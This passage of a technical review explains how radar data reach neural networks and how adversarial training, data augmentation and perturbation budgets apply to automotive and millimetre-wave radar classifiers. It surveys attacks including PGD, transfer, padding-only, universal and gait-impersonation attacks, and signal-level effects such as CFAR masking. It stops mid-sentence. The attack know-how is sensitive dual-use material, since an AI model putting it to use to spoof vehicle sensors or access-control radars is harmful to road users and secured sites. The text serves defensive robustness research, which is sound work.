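# Adversarial training and data augmentation for automotive and millimetre-wave radar networks

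## How radar data reach a neural network and how the network can be fooled

Automotive radars transmit radio waves and use the echoes to measure the distance, approach speed and direction of objects. Most of these radars work between 76 and 81 GHz, where the wavelength is about 4 millimetres, hence the name millimetre-wave radar. Similar sensors recognise gestures, falls and other human activities indoors. Neural networks now do much of the interpretation, taking processed radar data and returning a label such as "cyclist", or a box around a car. As with networks that work on photographs, a small, deliberately chosen change to the input can make them return a wrong answer. Adversarial training and data augmentation both train a network to resist altered inputs. How much either one helps depends on the form of the input and on where in the radar's processing a change can enter.

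### From chirp to digitised signal

The usual automotive type is frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radar. It transmits chirps, short sweeps whose frequency rises steadily with time. Iovescu and Rao (2020), in *The fundamentals of millimeter wave radar sensors*, an introduction from the chip maker Texas Instruments, give the example of a chirp that starts at 77 GHz and climbs by 4 GHz in 40 microseconds, a slope of 100 MHz per microsecond. An object at distance d returns a copy of the chirp after a delay of 2d/c, where c is the speed of light. By then the transmitted frequency has moved on. A component called a mixer combines the outgoing and incoming waves and outputs their difference, the intermediate-frequency (IF) signal. For a single object this is a steady tone of frequency

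f = S · 2d/c

where S is the slope of the chirp. An object 15 metres away gives a delay of 0.1 microseconds and a tone of 10 MHz. Several objects give several tones at once.

The tone also has a starting phase of 4πd/λ, where λ is the wavelength, and this phase is far more sensitive to movement than the frequency is. Moving the object one millimetre turns the phase by about half a cycle but shifts the 10 MHz tone by less than 700 Hz. Motion also adds a Doppler term to the frequency. *Beyond Point Clouds* (2021), which describes an object detector for high-resolution automotive radar, gives this term as twice the carrier frequency times the speed, divided by c. At 20 metres per second it is about 10 kHz, a thousandth of the tone in the example.

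A band-pass filter then compensates for the weakness of distant echoes, and an analogue-to-digital converter samples the result at more than twice the highest expected tone frequency. The filter also suppresses signals outside its band, which limits what a hostile transmitter can put into the data, but it does not protect against signals inside the band. *Resource-efficient Deep Neural Networks for Automotive Radar Interference Mitigation* (Rock, Roth and colleagues, 2022) models the digitised IF signal as the sum of object echoes, interference from other radars, and noise. A signal deliberately transmitted at the radar adds to this sum, and every later step processes it along with the genuine echoes.

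### The range-Doppler map

The radar arranges the samples in a matrix, with each chirp's samples along one axis and successive chirps along the other. A Fourier transform along each chirp separates the tones, and each peak marks an object at a certain range. The chirp's bandwidth B sets the range resolution at c/2B, which is 3.75 centimetres for a 4 GHz sweep.

From one chirp to the next, a moving object's peak stays in practically the same range cell but its phase turns by an amount Δφ. The speed follows from

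v = λΔφ / (4πT)

where T is the time between chirps. A second Fourier transform, taken across the chirps, sorts the contents of each range cell by how fast their phase turns, and so by speed. The outcome is the range-Doppler map, an array of echo strength by distance and radial speed. The speed reading is unambiguous only while the phase turns by less than half a cycle between chirps. With chirps 40 microseconds apart that allows about 24 metres per second, and a faster object appears at a false speed.

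Both transforms are reversible, so they lose no information. Each cell of the map is a complex number with a magnitude and a phase. Rock and colleagues keep both by feeding the real and imaginary parts to their network as two channels, though their network removes interference rather than classifying objects. *Exploring Radar Data Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, Guan and colleagues, 2023) describes picture-like maps that hold only the magnitudes. A classifier or detector that receives such a map loses the phase and therefore the object's direction, which the radar finds by comparing phases between receiving antennas. The map still has its weak cells, including noise and clutter. Keeping them preserves faint objects, but it also gives an attacker who can edit the map thousands of dim cells to alter.

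### The micro-Doppler spectrogram

When a person walks, the torso moves within a narrow band of low speeds, while the arms and legs swing through a wider range and reflect radar more weakly. A micro-Doppler spectrogram shows how these speeds and reflection strengths change over time. Most of the direct evidence on adversarial training for radar comes from classifiers that take these spectrograms as input.

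Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption Robustness Analysis of Radar Micro-Doppler Classification for Human Activity Recognition*, describe two ways to make a micro-Doppler spectrogram. For a complete recording, they join all the chirps into one long sequence, apply the range transform, filter out stationary objects, and then run a Fourier transform over a sliding time window. For continuous monitoring, they compute one range-Doppler map for each frame (a batch of chirps) and add up the range cells in the region of interest to get a single column of signal strength at each speed. Successive columns placed side by side form the spectrogram.

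Adding up the range cells discards distance, so two people at different ranges within the region merge into one pattern. The resulting spectrogram shows power, so it contains no phase. Lengthening the time window separates speeds more clearly but blurs rapid movement. Yao and colleagues note that the format suits classification but is of little use for locating objects. Zhou and colleagues resize each spectrogram to 224 by 224 cells before it enters the network, so a change to one input cell may not correspond to a change in any single measurement.

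### The point cloud

Of the radar data formats, the point cloud discards the most information. To make one, the radar keeps only the cells of the range-Doppler map that exceed a detection threshold. The common method, constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection, sets a separate threshold for each cell. It estimates the background from nearby cells, excluding the adjacent ones, and multiplies the estimate by a fixed factor. The test uses only signal strength. For example, the pipeline in *Radar-Inertial Odometry For Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation* (2026), built for small drones, averages the maps from all antennas and squares the magnitude of each cell before thresholding.

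After CFAR detection, the processor uses phase again, but only for the cells that passed the threshold. For example, *Tesla-Rapture* (2021), a gesture-recognition system that uses a 77 GHz sensor, computes the angle transform only at the peaks that CFAR selected. Each resulting point has a position, a radial speed and a strength. Everything below the threshold is discarded, including some small or weakly reflecting objects. Pedestrians often appear as only a few points.

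Added energy that stays below the threshold usually creates no new point, but slightly more can push a cell over it and create one. Disturbing the neighbouring cells can also remove a point. Suppose eight reference cells each have a power of 2 and the threshold is 5 times their average. The threshold is then 10, and a cell at 12 counts as a detection. If one reference cell rises to 10, the average becomes 3 and the threshold 15, so the object is no longer detected although its own echo has not changed. Yao and colleagues describe this effect in ordinary traffic, where a second object nearby can hide the first from CFAR variants that average the background.

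### Adversarial examples, budgets and routes of attack

An adversarial example is an input that closely resembles a genuine one but leads the network to a wrong output. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. In most work with spectrograms, no cell may change by more than ε, which is called an L∞ norm limit. On a spectrogram scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.10 allows every cell to change by up to a tenth of the full scale. A budget is hard to interpret without its unit and the point in the processing chain where it applies, because 0.10 on a scaled spectrogram has no fixed equivalent in transmitted power.

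Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. The taxonomy of machine-learning attacks from the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, including the network's architecture and training data. Few real attackers know that much, but assuming they do is useful for testing a defence against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the network's internals. The attacker can submit inputs and observe the outputs, or find examples that fool a substitute network and rely on them to fool the real one. Grey-box attacks fall between the two.

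These terms are harder to apply to radar because an attacker may lack knowledge of the network, the radar, or both. The 2025 survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* uses "white-box" for spoofing attacks that require detailed prior knowledge of the target radar, and "black-box" for systems such as MadRadar, which estimates an unknown radar's operating parameters in real time. A black-box result in the radar literature may therefore concern chirp timing without involving network weights.

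How an attack enters the system matters as much as what the attacker knows. A digital attack edits stored data or the network's input directly and can set each cell independently. An injected signal is a radio transmission aimed at the radar, and it must pass through the mixer, the filter and the Fourier transforms before it reaches the network. The attacker can choose the waveform but not the value of a single spectrogram cell, because the processing spreads the waveform's energy over many cells. The natural measure of attack strength also differs. *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026), whose test bench uses a second radar as the hostile transmitter, gives attack strength as the ratio of attack power to signal power.

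A perturbation that works digitally may fail when transmitted over the air. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, identify three causes: timing drift shifts the samples, oscillator error and relative motion rotate their phase, and the receiver adds noise. A perturbation tuned to exact sample positions loses its effect under these distortions, so they optimise the attack over many random shifts, rotations and noise levels. They study networks that recognise jamming in electronic warfare, and their physical tests are simulated, but automotive receivers face the same kinds of distortion. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about activity recognition, where the processing chain makes data-level attacks hard to carry out on a working radar.

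### How an attack finds its perturbation

During training, a network's loss measures how badly its output fits the correct label. An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each cell, the direction of change that makes the output worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, uses this information once. It moves every cell by the whole budget in the harmful direction:

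x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original input, x′ the altered one and ∇L the gradient.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack for training and testing. Its update is

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L) ]

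where Π, the projection, returns any cell that has left the budget to the nearest allowed value.

If a spectrogram cell starts at 0.50 with a budget of 0.10, its value must stay between 0.40 and 0.60. If the step is 0.04 and raising the value increases the loss throughout, the first step takes the cell to 0.54 and the second to 0.58. The third would take it to 0.62, outside the interval, so the projection brings it back to 0.60. Further steps leave it there unless the gradient changes sign. Zhou and colleagues also keep every value between 0 and 1, so a cell that starts at 0.95 can rise only to 1.00.

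FGSM would have put this cell at 0.60 in a single step. PGD's advantage appears across the whole input, because once thousands of cells have moved, the gradient at some of them reverses. PGD can then change direction at those cells, whereas FGSM has already used its full budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from handwritten digits and small photographs, and it does not rule out a rare, worse perturbation that PGD misses.

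### Worst-case and average robustness

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training objective. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, which they trace back to the statistician Abraham Wald, the aim is to find

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label, δ for a perturbation within the budget, and E for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates. The outer minimum is ordinary training, carried out on the perturbed inputs. If the true inner maximum were small for a given input, no allowed perturbation of that input could fool the network. Practice falls well short of this. Mądry and colleagues' best network for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, classified 46% of the images correctly under their strongest attacks.

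Augmentation replaces the inner maximum with an average:

min over θ of E[ average over T of L(θ, T(x), y) ]

T is a random alteration, such as added noise, a time shift or a masked strip, that is not optimised against the network. Zhou and colleagues make the same distinction when they measure results. Corruption robustness is a classifier's average performance over a set of distortions, and adversarial robustness is its performance under the worst small perturbation. They treat all distortions as equally likely because nobody knows how often each occurs in reality.

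The gap between the effects of random and worst-case perturbations grows with the size of the input. A 224 by 224 spectrogram has 50,176 cells. If a linear classifier gives each cell a weight of plus or minus 0.01, an attacker who moves every cell by 0.10 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by about 50. If each cell instead moves by 0.10 up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.22, which is 224 times smaller. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proved a general version of this. For a typical linear classifier with d inputs, random noise has to be larger than the worst-case perturbation by a factor of the order of √d to change the label. The result extends to networks whose decision boundaries are nearly flat close to the data, and experiments on image classifiers supported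 it.

Training on random noise should therefore do little against a deliberate attack of the same size, and Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. An ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Two networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, practically no improvement. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%. The test used the same one-step attack as the training, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) notes that FGSM training was insufficient against PGD.

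*PRBench* (2025), a benchmark that compares training methods for robustness to worst-case and random perturbations, found that adversarial training, which targets the worst case, often also improved resistance to random perturbations. However, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls adversarial training overly conservative and proposes a compromise in which the network has to withstand most, but not all, perturbations within the budget.

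A more basic reason to keep augmentation for radar is that some corrupted inputs fall outside the perturbation budget. A missing stretch of a spectrogram, or a burst of interference from a passing car, can change some cells by far more than 0.10. Even a perfect solution of the min-max problem would give no guarantee for such inputs.

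## Choosing the attack to train against

Adversarial training uses an attack to produce its examples, so the defender has to decide in advance which attacker to imitate. Besides the budget, the defender must choose where the attacker enters the processing chain, what they know about the network and its training data, whether they want any error or a particular one, and whether one perturbation has to work on many inputs. A robustness figure means little unless it is reported with these choices. In one set of gesture-recognition experiments, the same attack succeeded every time for attackers who had the network's weights, but only 13% to 79% of the time for attackers who did not, depending on the networks and what else the attacker knew.

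### Where the attacker enters

*RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* divides radio sensing into four stages: collecting the signal, cleaning it, extracting features and predicting. An attacker can interfere at any of them. *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues, 2021) considers a smart home in which a radar recognises hand gestures, and identifies three points of attack: while the radar generates its frames, while the frames travel to a server in the house, and just before the network reads them. Adversarial radio noise and spoofing equipment work through the antenna, so they can act only while the radar is generating frames. An attacker would have to break into the system to alter frames on the way to the server or on it.

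Some attackers act earlier still, by corrupting the training data. *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping* (2026) describes three ways of choosing which training labels to falsify, and in some of its tests up to 40% of the labels are wrong. During training, its defence prioritises examples whose labels look trustworthy. Adversarial training does not defend against this attack, because its objective treats every label as correct. If a recording of a fall were labelled "sitting", adversarial training would teach the network to classify every perturbation of that recording within the budget as "sitting".

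### What the attacker knows and wants

Attacks range from white-box to black-box depending on what the attacker has, which may be the trained weights, only the training data, only the architecture, or only similar data. An attacker without the weights computes the perturbation on a substitute network, called a surrogate, and the perturbation has to transfer to the real network.

Ozbulak and colleagues also rank the attacker's goals by difficulty. The easiest is to lower the network's confidence. Next comes an untargeted attack, which aims at any wrong label, and then a targeted attack, which aims at one chosen wrong label. The hardest goal on their list is to obtain a chosen label while altering only part of the input. In PGD the difference between untargeted and targeted is small. The untargeted version steps uphill on the loss for the correct label, and the targeted version steps downhill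 on the loss for the chosen label t:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) − α · sign(∇L(θ, x(t), t)) ]

The t in brackets counts steps. Success rates for targeted and untargeted attacks are not comparable. If a perturbation turns "swipe left" into "thumb up", an untargeted attack has succeeded, but a targeted attack aiming for "swipe right" has failed.

### Four attackers against a gesture recogniser

Ozbulak and colleagues used 2,347 recordings of six gestures, which nine people made in front of a low-power FMCW radar. Each input was a sequence of 50 range-Doppler maps of 80 by 126 cells, or about half a million values between 0 and 1. They padded recordings that were too short with copies of the data set's median frame.

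They trained three networks, the smallest of which was a 3D convolutional network (3D-CNN) with about 650,000 weights. The second was a ResNeXt, an image architecture adapted to sequences, with 8.1 million weights. The third, a CNN-LSTM with 17.8 million weights, processes each frame separately and then follows the sequence with a memory layer. No person appeared in both the training and test data of a network. Clean accuracy was modest, at 74%, 72% and 67%. To imitate attackers with different knowledge, they divided the people into two groups and trained each architecture once on each group.

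All the attacks were targeted, meaning they aimed to produce a chosen label. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) is essentially PGD started from the unaltered input. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) looks for the smallest perturbation that produces the chosen label by a comfortable margin. It measures size by the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes. The attacker had one second of computing time per recording, enough for about 200 BIM steps or 72 CW steps against the 3D-CNN. Altered values had to stay within the range found in real frames and be one of 256 grey levels. The researchers edited stored frames and did not transmit any radar signals.

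| What the attacker has | Surrogate → target | BIM | CW | Padding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 3D-CNN → same network | 100% | 97% | 84% |
| | ResNeXt → same network | 100% | 99% | 74% |
| Its architecture and similar data | 3D-CNN → 3D-CNN | 79% | 54% | 68% |
| | ResNeXt → ResNeXt | 35% | 31% | 51% |
| Its training data | 3D-CNN → ResNeXt | 35% | 30% | 48% |
| | ResNeXt → 3D-CNN | 28% | 27% | 28% |
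| Similar data only | 3D-CNN → ResNeXt | 30% | 21% | 41% |
| | ResNeXt → 3D-CNN | 19% | 18% | 25% |

When the attacker had the model's weights, BIM's largest change to any cell had a median of at most 0.003, about one grey level. Successful black-box perturbations were also small, with medians between 0.006 and 0.012. The CNN-LSTM was no safer, as BIM succeeded every time with its weights and between 13% and 38% of the time without them.

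The black-box figures probably understate what an attacker with more time could do. Ozbulak and colleagues attribute the low rates mainly to the one-second limit, which also explains why CW, the slower and more refined attack, did worse than BIM. But these networks already misclassified about a quarter of clean recordings. If those errors were spread evenly over the five wrong labels, each label would appear about 5% of the time without any attack, so a small part of the 18% or 19% in the last row may be ordinary error.

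It is unclear whether keeping the architecture or the training data secret protects a network more. Against the 3D-CNN, an attacker who knew the architecture succeeded 79% of the time, while one who had the training data instead succeeded 28% of the time. Against the ResNeXt, both attackers succeeded 35% of the time.

### An attack on the padding alone

The last column of the table comes from an attack that altered only the padding after the gesture. At each step Ozbulak and colleagues changed the three padding frames that they had so far altered least. This spread the perturbation over all the padding; otherwise, the changes were concentrated in a few frames and did not reliably fool the network. The attacker can compute the pattern once and reuse it, which removes the time pressure. The attack did better than BIM in four of the six black-box cases in the table, but it made larger changes,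 typically 0.010 to 0.012 in the most altered cell. Long recordings, including many of those of shaking and drumming, need hardly any padding, so they left little or nothing for the attack to alter.

An attacker could not carry out this attack with a radio signal, because software adds the padding after the radar has produced its data. A designer can remove most of the vulnerability without retraining by having the system rewrite the padding immediately before the input reaches the network. This defence fails only if the attacker controls that step too.

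The padding result also shows how a standard attack can miss a weakness. Ozbulak and colleagues found that CW's changes were concentrated in the frames that contributed most to the prediction, with considerably less in the padding. A defender who tested with CW alone would have had little reason to suspect the padding. The study did not test any defence.

### One perturbation for many inputs

An attacker who tailors a perturbation to one recording must have that recording. With a live sensor this is awkward, because the complete recording of a gesture exists only when the gesture is over. A universal perturbation avoids the problem: the attacker computes a single pattern δ in advance and adds it to whatever comes. If it also has to produce a chosen label t, the attacker looks for

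min over δ of the average over i of L(θ, x(i) + δ, t)

where the x(i) are example recordings and no cell of δ may exceed ε. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018), on networks that classify radio signals, builds a universal perturbation from the loss gradients of many inputs, after scaling each gradient to the same length.

A "universal" attack usually still requires the attacker to know something. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) includes a universal attack as one of its baselines. This attack stretches many perturbations to a common length, then averages them into one fixed pattern per activity. The attacker must fit the pattern to the length of the activity under way, and so must know beforehand how long that activity will last.

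*Universal Targeted Adversarial Attacks Against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, INFOCOM 2023) uses a single pattern to make a millimetre-wave radar recogniser output a chosen label. A 2024 book chapter of the same title by Xie, Guo and colleagues reports effective white-box and black-box attacks on the two prevalent kinds of activity recogniser: voxel-based models, which sort the radar's reflections into a grid of small cubes, and heatmap-based models, which take picture-like maps. A defender therefore cannot assume that switching from heatmaps to voxels removes the threat. However, these attacks changed the recogniser's data digitally, so it remains unclear whether a transmitter could reproduce the patterns.

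Wi-Fi sensing gives some idea of how much physical limits would weaken such an attacker. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) tested universal perturbations with a tenth of the signal's power against networks that recognise activities. Constraints meant to keep the perturbation realistic cut the average success rate from 59.1% to 30.3% on one data set and from 72.3% to 20.5% on another, though results varied widely between networks. Networks that identify people were much harder to fool in this way, with average success rates of 0.4% and 5.5%. The percentages do not carry over to radar, because Wi-Fi channel data differ from radar maps, but the drop is a reason to doubt that unconstrained digital results describe what an attacker could do over the air.

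### Passing as someone else

*Adversarial Attacks on Gait Recognition Based on Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures* (Yang and Yang, 2026) studied an attacker who has no access to the network and wants the radar to identify them as a specific other person, for example at a controlled entrance. The radar sends ultra-wideband pulses at 3.1 to 4.8 GHz, well below the millimetre-wave band, but the networks receive micro-Doppler spectrograms much like those from FMCW radars. The dataset contains 4,755 spectrograms of six people walking towards and away from the radar. Yang and Yang tested four general image classifiers and three networks designed for radar, using each in turn as the surrogate for attacks on all seven. The perturbation budget was 16/255, or about 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. They, too, altered stored spectrograms and did not transmit attack signals.

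Their method, GAC-Attack, starts from an iterative gradient attack with momentum, which lets earlier steps influence the direction of the next, and adds remedies for two problems. First, different people's gaits look alike to a network, so a perturbation meant to make it identify one person can easily make it identify another. The attack therefore also uses the surrogate's full set of probabilities for genuine recordings of the target person, and at each step it subtracts the direction that leads to a randomly chosen other person. Second, a perturbation can depend on peculiarities of the surrogate. To reduce this dependence, the attack computes the loss on the whole spectrogram and on three partial copies, each of which keeps one region where the gradient is strong and fills the rest with background values. According to Yang and Yang, the traces of swinging limbs hold most of what different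 networks use in common.

GAC-Attack reached an average success rate of 35.5%, against 28.5% for the best of seven existing methods. Both averages include the cases in which surrogate and target were the same network, where success was close to 100%. Without those cases, the published results for individual pairs work out at about 25% and 18%. The average also hides a strong pattern:

| GAC-Attack, different networks only | Target: image classifier | Target: radar design |
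|---|---|---|
| Surrogate: image classifier | 46% | 15% |
| Surrogate: radar design | 10% | 30% |

An attacker who guesses the right family of network does about three times as well as one who guesses wrong. An unusual architecture therefore gives some protection while it stays secret, but that protection is not very reliable. Attacks built on ResNet18, one of the image classifiers, still produced the attacker's chosen identity in about 24% of attempts against two of the three radar designs.

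On a second data set, in which the same number of people also ran, jumped, crawled and boxed, the average was 32.1%, compared with 28.1% for the next best method, again including the white-box cases.

One of Yang and Yang's supplementary tests deserves more attention than their main result, which overstated both the networks' clean accuracy and their robustness to the attack. In the main experiment, they cut spectrograms from heavily overlapping stretches of signal, so near-copies could appear in both the training and the test data. When they instead trained on the first eight groups of recordings and tested on the last two, clean accuracy fell from 95–99% to 72–84%, and the attack's average success rate rose to 46.8%.

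Yang and Yang did not train any network to resist the attack, and the closest they came to a defence was a test with added noise. The attack worked as well as before (35.8%) with noise at a hundredth of the signal's power, and succeeded 32.5% of the time with noise at a tenth.

### What to train on and what to keep for testing

For training, the sensible default is an untargeted white-box attack such as PGD, computed separately for each input and allowed to alter all of it, including the padding. The inner maximum of the min-max objective covers every perturbation within the budget, whether it is a universal pattern, is transferred from a surrogate model or changes only the padding. Resistance to transferred examples, by contrast, would have been little evidence that Ozbulak and colleagues' 3D-CNN could withstand an attacker with its weights.

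Computing time supports the same choice. GAC-Attack took 1.25 seconds per spectrogram with ResNet18 as the surrogate, so a single pass through the 3,965 training spectrograms would take about 83 minutes, and training needs many passes. A defender could generate the examples once and reuse them, but they would no longer be adapted to the network as it changes, which is the point of adversarial training.

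The specialised attacks belong in the test because PGD only approximates the inner maximum. If examples from a surrogate do more damage than white-box PGD within the same budget, PGD has missed stronger perturbations, and the robust accuracy measured with it is too high. A padding-only attack checks a region that other attacks may miss. Targeted attacks are worth running towards each label that would do real harm if predicted wrongly, such as the identity of someone with access to a building, since high overall robust accuracy can hide one dangerous confusion. Universal patterns need a separate test with random shifts in time, because they are closest to what an attacker could transmit without knowing the input.

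This division is inferred from the training objective; neither Ozbulak and colleagues nor Yang and Yang compared radar networks trained in different ways. The division also holds only for perturbations within the training budget. Changes of 0.003 were enough to defeat the gesture networks, but a network trained to resist changes of that size might not resist Yang and Yang's perturbations, which could be about twenty times as large.

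## Setting the size of the perturbation

That twentyfold difference may not hold for the radio signals behind the two datasets. Both figures refer to arrays scaled from 0 to 1, but one is for range-Doppler maps and the other for micro-Doppler spectrograms. A defender who copies an ε without its unit, scaling and place in the processing chain may train a network against changes that no transmitter could produce, or against changes far smaller than those a cheap transmitter could produce.

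### Norms and power ratios

An L∞ limit caps the change to each value separately, while an L2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For an input with n values, the L2 norm of the change lies between its L∞ norm and √n times its L∞ norm. In a 224 by 224 spectrogram, an L∞ limit of 0.10 therefore permits an L2 norm of up to 22.4. An L2 limit of 0.10 is much tighter, permitting a change of 0.10 in a single cell or about 0.00045 in every cell.

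The choice of norm can reverse the ranking of two attacks. When Ozbulak and colleagues attacked their 3D-CNN with full knowledge of its weights, CW had a smaller median L2 norm than BIM (0.50 against 0.79) but a larger median change to a single cell (0.02 against 0.003). The L2 norm also depends on how much data it covers. They note that a perturbation with a norm of 3.45 is visible in one frame but hard to see when spread over 30, and they calculate each frame's share as 3.45/30, or 0.115. Under the usual definition, however, the squares of the frames' norms add up, so an even share is 3.45/√30, or 0.63.

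Engineers express the power ratio of an injected signal to the genuine echo in decibels (dB), calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A difference of 10 dB is a factor of 10 in power, and 6 dB is a factor of about 4 in power or 2 in amplitude. Papers need to state the denominator because it is not always the power of the echo. *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* divides by the power of the sensing waveform instead.

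### From ε to decibels

Suppose a designer expresses a spectrogram in decibels, keeps a range of 60 dB and maps it onto 0 to 1. An ε of 0.10 then lets each cell change by up to 6 dB. To raise a cell by 6 dB, an attacker has to double its amplitude. An injected signal that arrives in phase with the echo must be as strong as the echo to do this. If the phases are random, the powers add on average, and the signal needs about three times the echo's power. To lower the cell by 6 dB, the attacker needs a signal with half the echo's amplitude, and so a quarter of its power, in antiphase with the echo.

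More generally, if the injected signal has r times the echo's power in that cell, the level can change by anything between

20 · log₁₀|1 − √r| and 20 · log₁₀(1 + √r) decibels.

With r = 0.25 the range runs from −6 to +3.5 dB. With r = 1 it runs from complete cancellation to +6 dB.

Lowering a cell thus takes less power than raising it but requires much more precise timing. One cycle at 77 GHz lasts 13 picoseconds. If the antiphase signal is off by a sixth of a cycle, about 2 picoseconds or 0.65 millimetres of path, it lowers the cell by little more than 1 dB instead of 6 dB. A defender who thinks attackers cannot achieve this precision could use an asymmetric budget, with a large limit on increases and a small one on decreases.

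All this assumes a logarithmic scale. If the designer scales the magnitudes linearly, the faintest cell in the same 60 dB range is 0.001. Adding 0.10 raises that cell by 40 dB, while subtracting 0.10 from the strongest cell lowers it by only 0.9 dB. On the logarithmic scale, every cell can change by up to the same ratio, so raising the strongest cell by a given ratio takes a million times as much power as raising the faintest by that ratio.

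If the software scales each spectrogram separately to fill the interval from 0 to 1, the same ε corresponds to more decibels in a recording with a wider range. An ε of 0.10 means 4 dB in a recording that spans 40 dB and 8 dB in one that spans 80 dB.

### Processing gain

The radar's signal processing can also increase or decrease a perturbation budget. For example, the 77 GHz radar used for Zhou and colleagues' swimming data records frames of 128 chirps with 256 samples each. An attacker might inject a steady tone that is 25 dB weaker than the noise in every raw sample. The two Fourier transforms combine all 32,768 samples in a frame. The tone's amplitudes add, so its power grows by a factor of 32,768 squared, while the noise power grows only by a factor of 32,768. This raises the tone relative to the noise by about 45 dB, with 24 dB from the range transform and 21 dB from the Doppler transform.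 The tone is therefore about 20 dB stronger than the noise in the range-Doppler map. In real radars, the gain is a few decibels smaller because of window functions and tones whose frequency falls between two cells.

An equally weak signal that resembles random noise stays 25 dB below the noise in every cell and raises the noise level by about 0.01 dB. Perturbations with the same power in the raw samples can therefore produce either a clear false target or no noticeable change.

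If the transforms are scaled to preserve energy, they do not change the L2 norm of the perturbation, but they can increase its L∞ norm by a factor of √32,768, or about 181. An attacker who may change each raw sample by 0.001 can therefore change one map cell by 0.18. Changing a single map cell by 0.10 requires a change of only about 0.00055 per raw sample.

This makes the L2 norm the better choice for converting a perturbation budget from one processing stage to another. Wang (2024) attacked networks that detect radio signals, and limited the perturbation's energy using an inequality between the L2 norms in the time and time-frequency domains. A perturbation with less than 3% of the signal's energy (about 15 dB below it) reduced mean average precision (mAP), the standard score for detectors, by 28.1%. The relation between the norms holds only while the processing is linear, so it no longer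 applies once the radar takes magnitudes, converts them to decibels or applies a detection threshold.

Some attacks compute a perturbation on the network's input and then convert it into a waveform. *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples*, a 2023 paper on radar-signal classifiers, does this with a time-frequency image and lists a tighter limit on the perturbation in the time domain as future work. A faint change to the image therefore does not prove that the transmitted signal would be weak.

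### Budgets in published work

Xing and colleagues justify their budget at more length than most. They allow changes of 0.05 to raw samples scaled from −1 to 1, and argue that this stays within the range of the transmitter's converter and hides the perturbation in clutter and quantisation noise (the rounding error of digitisation). The quantisation argument is weak, because a change of 0.05 is a fortieth of the full range and would disappear in the rounding only if the converter had about 40 levels, which is between 5 and 6 bits. In a 12-bit converter, the same change covers about 100 steps.

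Their other check is more convincing because it tests the budget at a point where the radar might detect the attack. They passed a simulated jamming signal, with and without the perturbation, through a matched filter, which compresses each radar pulse into a sharp peak. The perturbation took no power from the main peak and raised the noise floor by less than the CFAR detector tolerates.

Ozbulak and colleagues measured the size of the changes afterwards instead of setting ε in advance. They kept altered values between 0.31 and 0.83, which is just over half of the nominal 0-to-1 scale, so an ε of 0.10 would cover 19% of the range actually used. Rounding also erases changes much smaller than one grey level.

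Other budgets are harder to interpret. In *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*, Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues (2024) limit the perturbation to ±0.1 but do not state how they scaled the input. Their networks receive the real and imaginary parts of the spectrogram as separate channels, so the complex value of a cell can change by up to 0.14. Zhou and colleagues also use 0.1 and describe a valid range of 0 to 1, yet they normalise their inputs by the mean and standard deviation. If one standard deviation were 12 dB, a change of 0.1 on that scale would be 1.2 dB, a fifth of the 6 dB in the earlier example. In *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems*, Guesmi and Alouani (2022) apply their limits to the raw echoes of an ultra-wideband radar used to recognise cars, pedestrians, cyclists and trams.

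| Work | Where the limit applies | Limit | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozbulak and colleagues | Range-Doppler maps | None fixed; values kept within 0.31–0.83 | Decibels per unit |
| Zhou and colleagues | Micro-Doppler spectrograms | L∞, 0.1 | Which of two scales applies |
| Czerkawski and colleagues | Real and imaginary parts of spectrograms | L∞, 0.1 | Scaling of the input |
| Guesmi and Alouani | Raw ultra-wideband echoes | L∞, 0.001 to 0.05 | Unit of the samples |
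| Xing and colleagues | Raw samples from −1 to 1 | L∞, 0.05 | Whether each signal has its own scaling |
| *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* | Injected waveform | Power ratio of 0.1 in the restricted runs | Ratio to the echo |

The three figures of 0.1 describe three different things, so robust accuracies measured under these budgets do not form a ranking.

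### What a norm leaves out

A norm limits size but not shape. For an injected signal, the perturbations that matter are those that the radar's own processing can produce:

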